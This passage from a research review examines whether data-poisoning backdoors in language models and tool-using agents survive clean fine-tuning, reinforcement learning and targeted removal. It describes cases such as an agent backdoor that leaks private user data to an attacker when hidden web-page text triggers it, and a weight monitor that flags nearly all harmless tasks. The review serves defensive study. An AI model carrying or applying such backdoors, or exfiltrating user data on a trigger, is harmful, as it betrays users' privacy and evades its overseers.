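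In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on ASR. A poisoning rate that looks negligible can therefore be enough to backdoor a large model. Anthropic, which took part, notes that the study tested simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

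Seddik and Seddik developed their one-neuron model partly to explain this result, but the model explains only some of it. In their model, a smaller poisoned fraction requires a stronger trigger. The poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, so the attacker would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong with feature learning and 4.7 times as strong without it. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger. Larger models learn more from each example, which may make up the difference, but the one-neuron model does not include this effect.

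The poisoned documents were scattered at random through the training text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, about a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next on average. The effects accumulated, so the model must have retained something from each document through the clean training in between. This doesn't show how long the finished backdoor would last once the poison stopped.

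### Clean training without a suspected backdoor

For language models, researchers have mostly tested whether a backdoor persists through ordinary further training. This is a weaker test than a defence, because a developer teaching a model a new task stops once the model has learned it and does not try to move the weights away from a backdoor. Someone who suspects a backdoor can raise the learning rate, remove neurons or search for the trigger, and may accept some loss of performance.

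To study further pretraining, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a partly trained Pythia-6.9B that made it switch from English to German. Once ASR was close to 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, even though every mixture had produced nearly the same ASR at first. One backdoor faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

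This is relevant to the problem Zhao and colleagues left open, because a poison-only attacker controls the data and these backdoors differed only in their data. Backdoors with the same ASR at the end of poisoning can differ in durability, so an attacker might be able to choose data that makes a backdoor more durable. However, the poison in this experiment was much more concentrated than in the 250-document models, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors in those models persisted.

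Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. After a few batches of pure poison, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Qiu and colleagues used cover samples to make backdoors in image classifiers more precise, so that the trigger would be harder to reconstruct. A little clean training could therefore help the attacker.

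Fine-tuning on clean examples had a stronger effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on the harmless examples that followed brought ASR close to zero within 100,000 examples, however many poisoned ones they had used.

They did not put a model through the full instruction and safety training that developers use before release, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it as inconclusive. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others, in which backdoors planted during pretraining lasted through later fine-tuning if they made the model produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers. In another study they cite, Hubinger and others found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but those backdoors were planted after pretraining.

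### Backdoored agents

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes much more durable backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing websites. Developers train agents on traces, which are records of the steps taken in earlier tasks. The backdoor made the agent send private user information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared in something it read, such as hidden text on a web page. The agent could still complete the user's task, so its success rate did not reveal the backdoor.

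Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on poisoned traces and then fine-tuned them on clean ones. On τ-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, it was still 100% after thousands of clean examples.

The poisoning rates in these tests were very high, at 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues chose them to represent an attacker who publishes a ready-made model for others to adapt, and who can therefore use as much poison as they like. An attacker who slips traces into another developer's dataset could hardly expect to supply half of it. Far less poison was enough to plant the backdoor on τ-Bench, where 100 poisoned traces, or 2.5% of the data, gave an ASR of 97%, but the clean fine-tuning tests did not include a model poisoned at that rate.

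The choice of clean data may also have helped the backdoor survive. In the WebArena test, the clean traces came from the same collection as the original training data, with the poisoned ones removed. Boisvert and colleagues consider this a strong defence because it shows the agent the correct behaviour in a familiar setting. But the agent had already learned from that collection, so more training on it may have changed the agent little. Zhu and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning hardly changes a classifier that already fits the clean images. On τ-Bench, only 70 of the clean examples in each set came from the airline tasks used for testing, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

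A separate experiment used a more plausible poisoning rate of 5%, or 200 traces. Boisvert and colleagues then trained the agent further by reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. After three rounds, its success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while ASR had fallen only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never leaked data and the training had no leaks to discourage. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked the data, completed the task and received the full reward.

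These results seem to conflict with the near-zero ASR that Souly and colleagues reached in Llama. They trained their model on 100,000 clean examples, at least 20 times as many as the τ-Bench agents received. The behaviours also differ. Llama's developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests, whereas nothing in an agent's ordinary training discourages an extra tool call. The much higher poisoning rates may matter too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same backdoor with different amounts of poison and clean training.

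### Training that targets the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested something closer to a real defence, which they call simulated alignment. Their backdoor made models answer in German, so they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The examples discouraged the backdoor behaviour without containing the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced ASR to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

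As with logit-margin repulsion in image classifiers, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to know what the backdoor does. The defender of an image classifier can check a fixed list of classes, but a language model could have learned almost any behaviour. Safety training covers harmful answers but would not necessarily cover an agent that sends a customer's address to the wrong server.

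Souly and colleagues suggest that the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor was easy to weaken because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a few weights. This explanation is doubtful because Lukas and Kerschbaum's parameter-controlled backdoor also used few weights and was hard to remove, although they designed it to defeat one particular repair.

Boisvert and colleagues tested several safeguards on their agents, but none that repairs a model. One, Watch the Weights, checks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of those on WebArena. The high ASR in these agents is therefore evidence that the backdoor survives ordinary training, but little evidence about whether it would survive a defender's attempt to remove it.

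Researchers proposed several methods for removing backdoors from language models in 2026. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses weight orthogonalisation, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning can extend to triggers the defender doesn't know. To test survival as it is defined for image classifiers, researchers would apply these methods to models poisoned through data alone, at realistic rates, and set a limit on the loss of general skill. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoning without the training data, includes a suitable public set of poisoned language models whose backdoors have high ASR. Some of those models also had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak, so a removal test would need to measure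 more than the response to the trigger.
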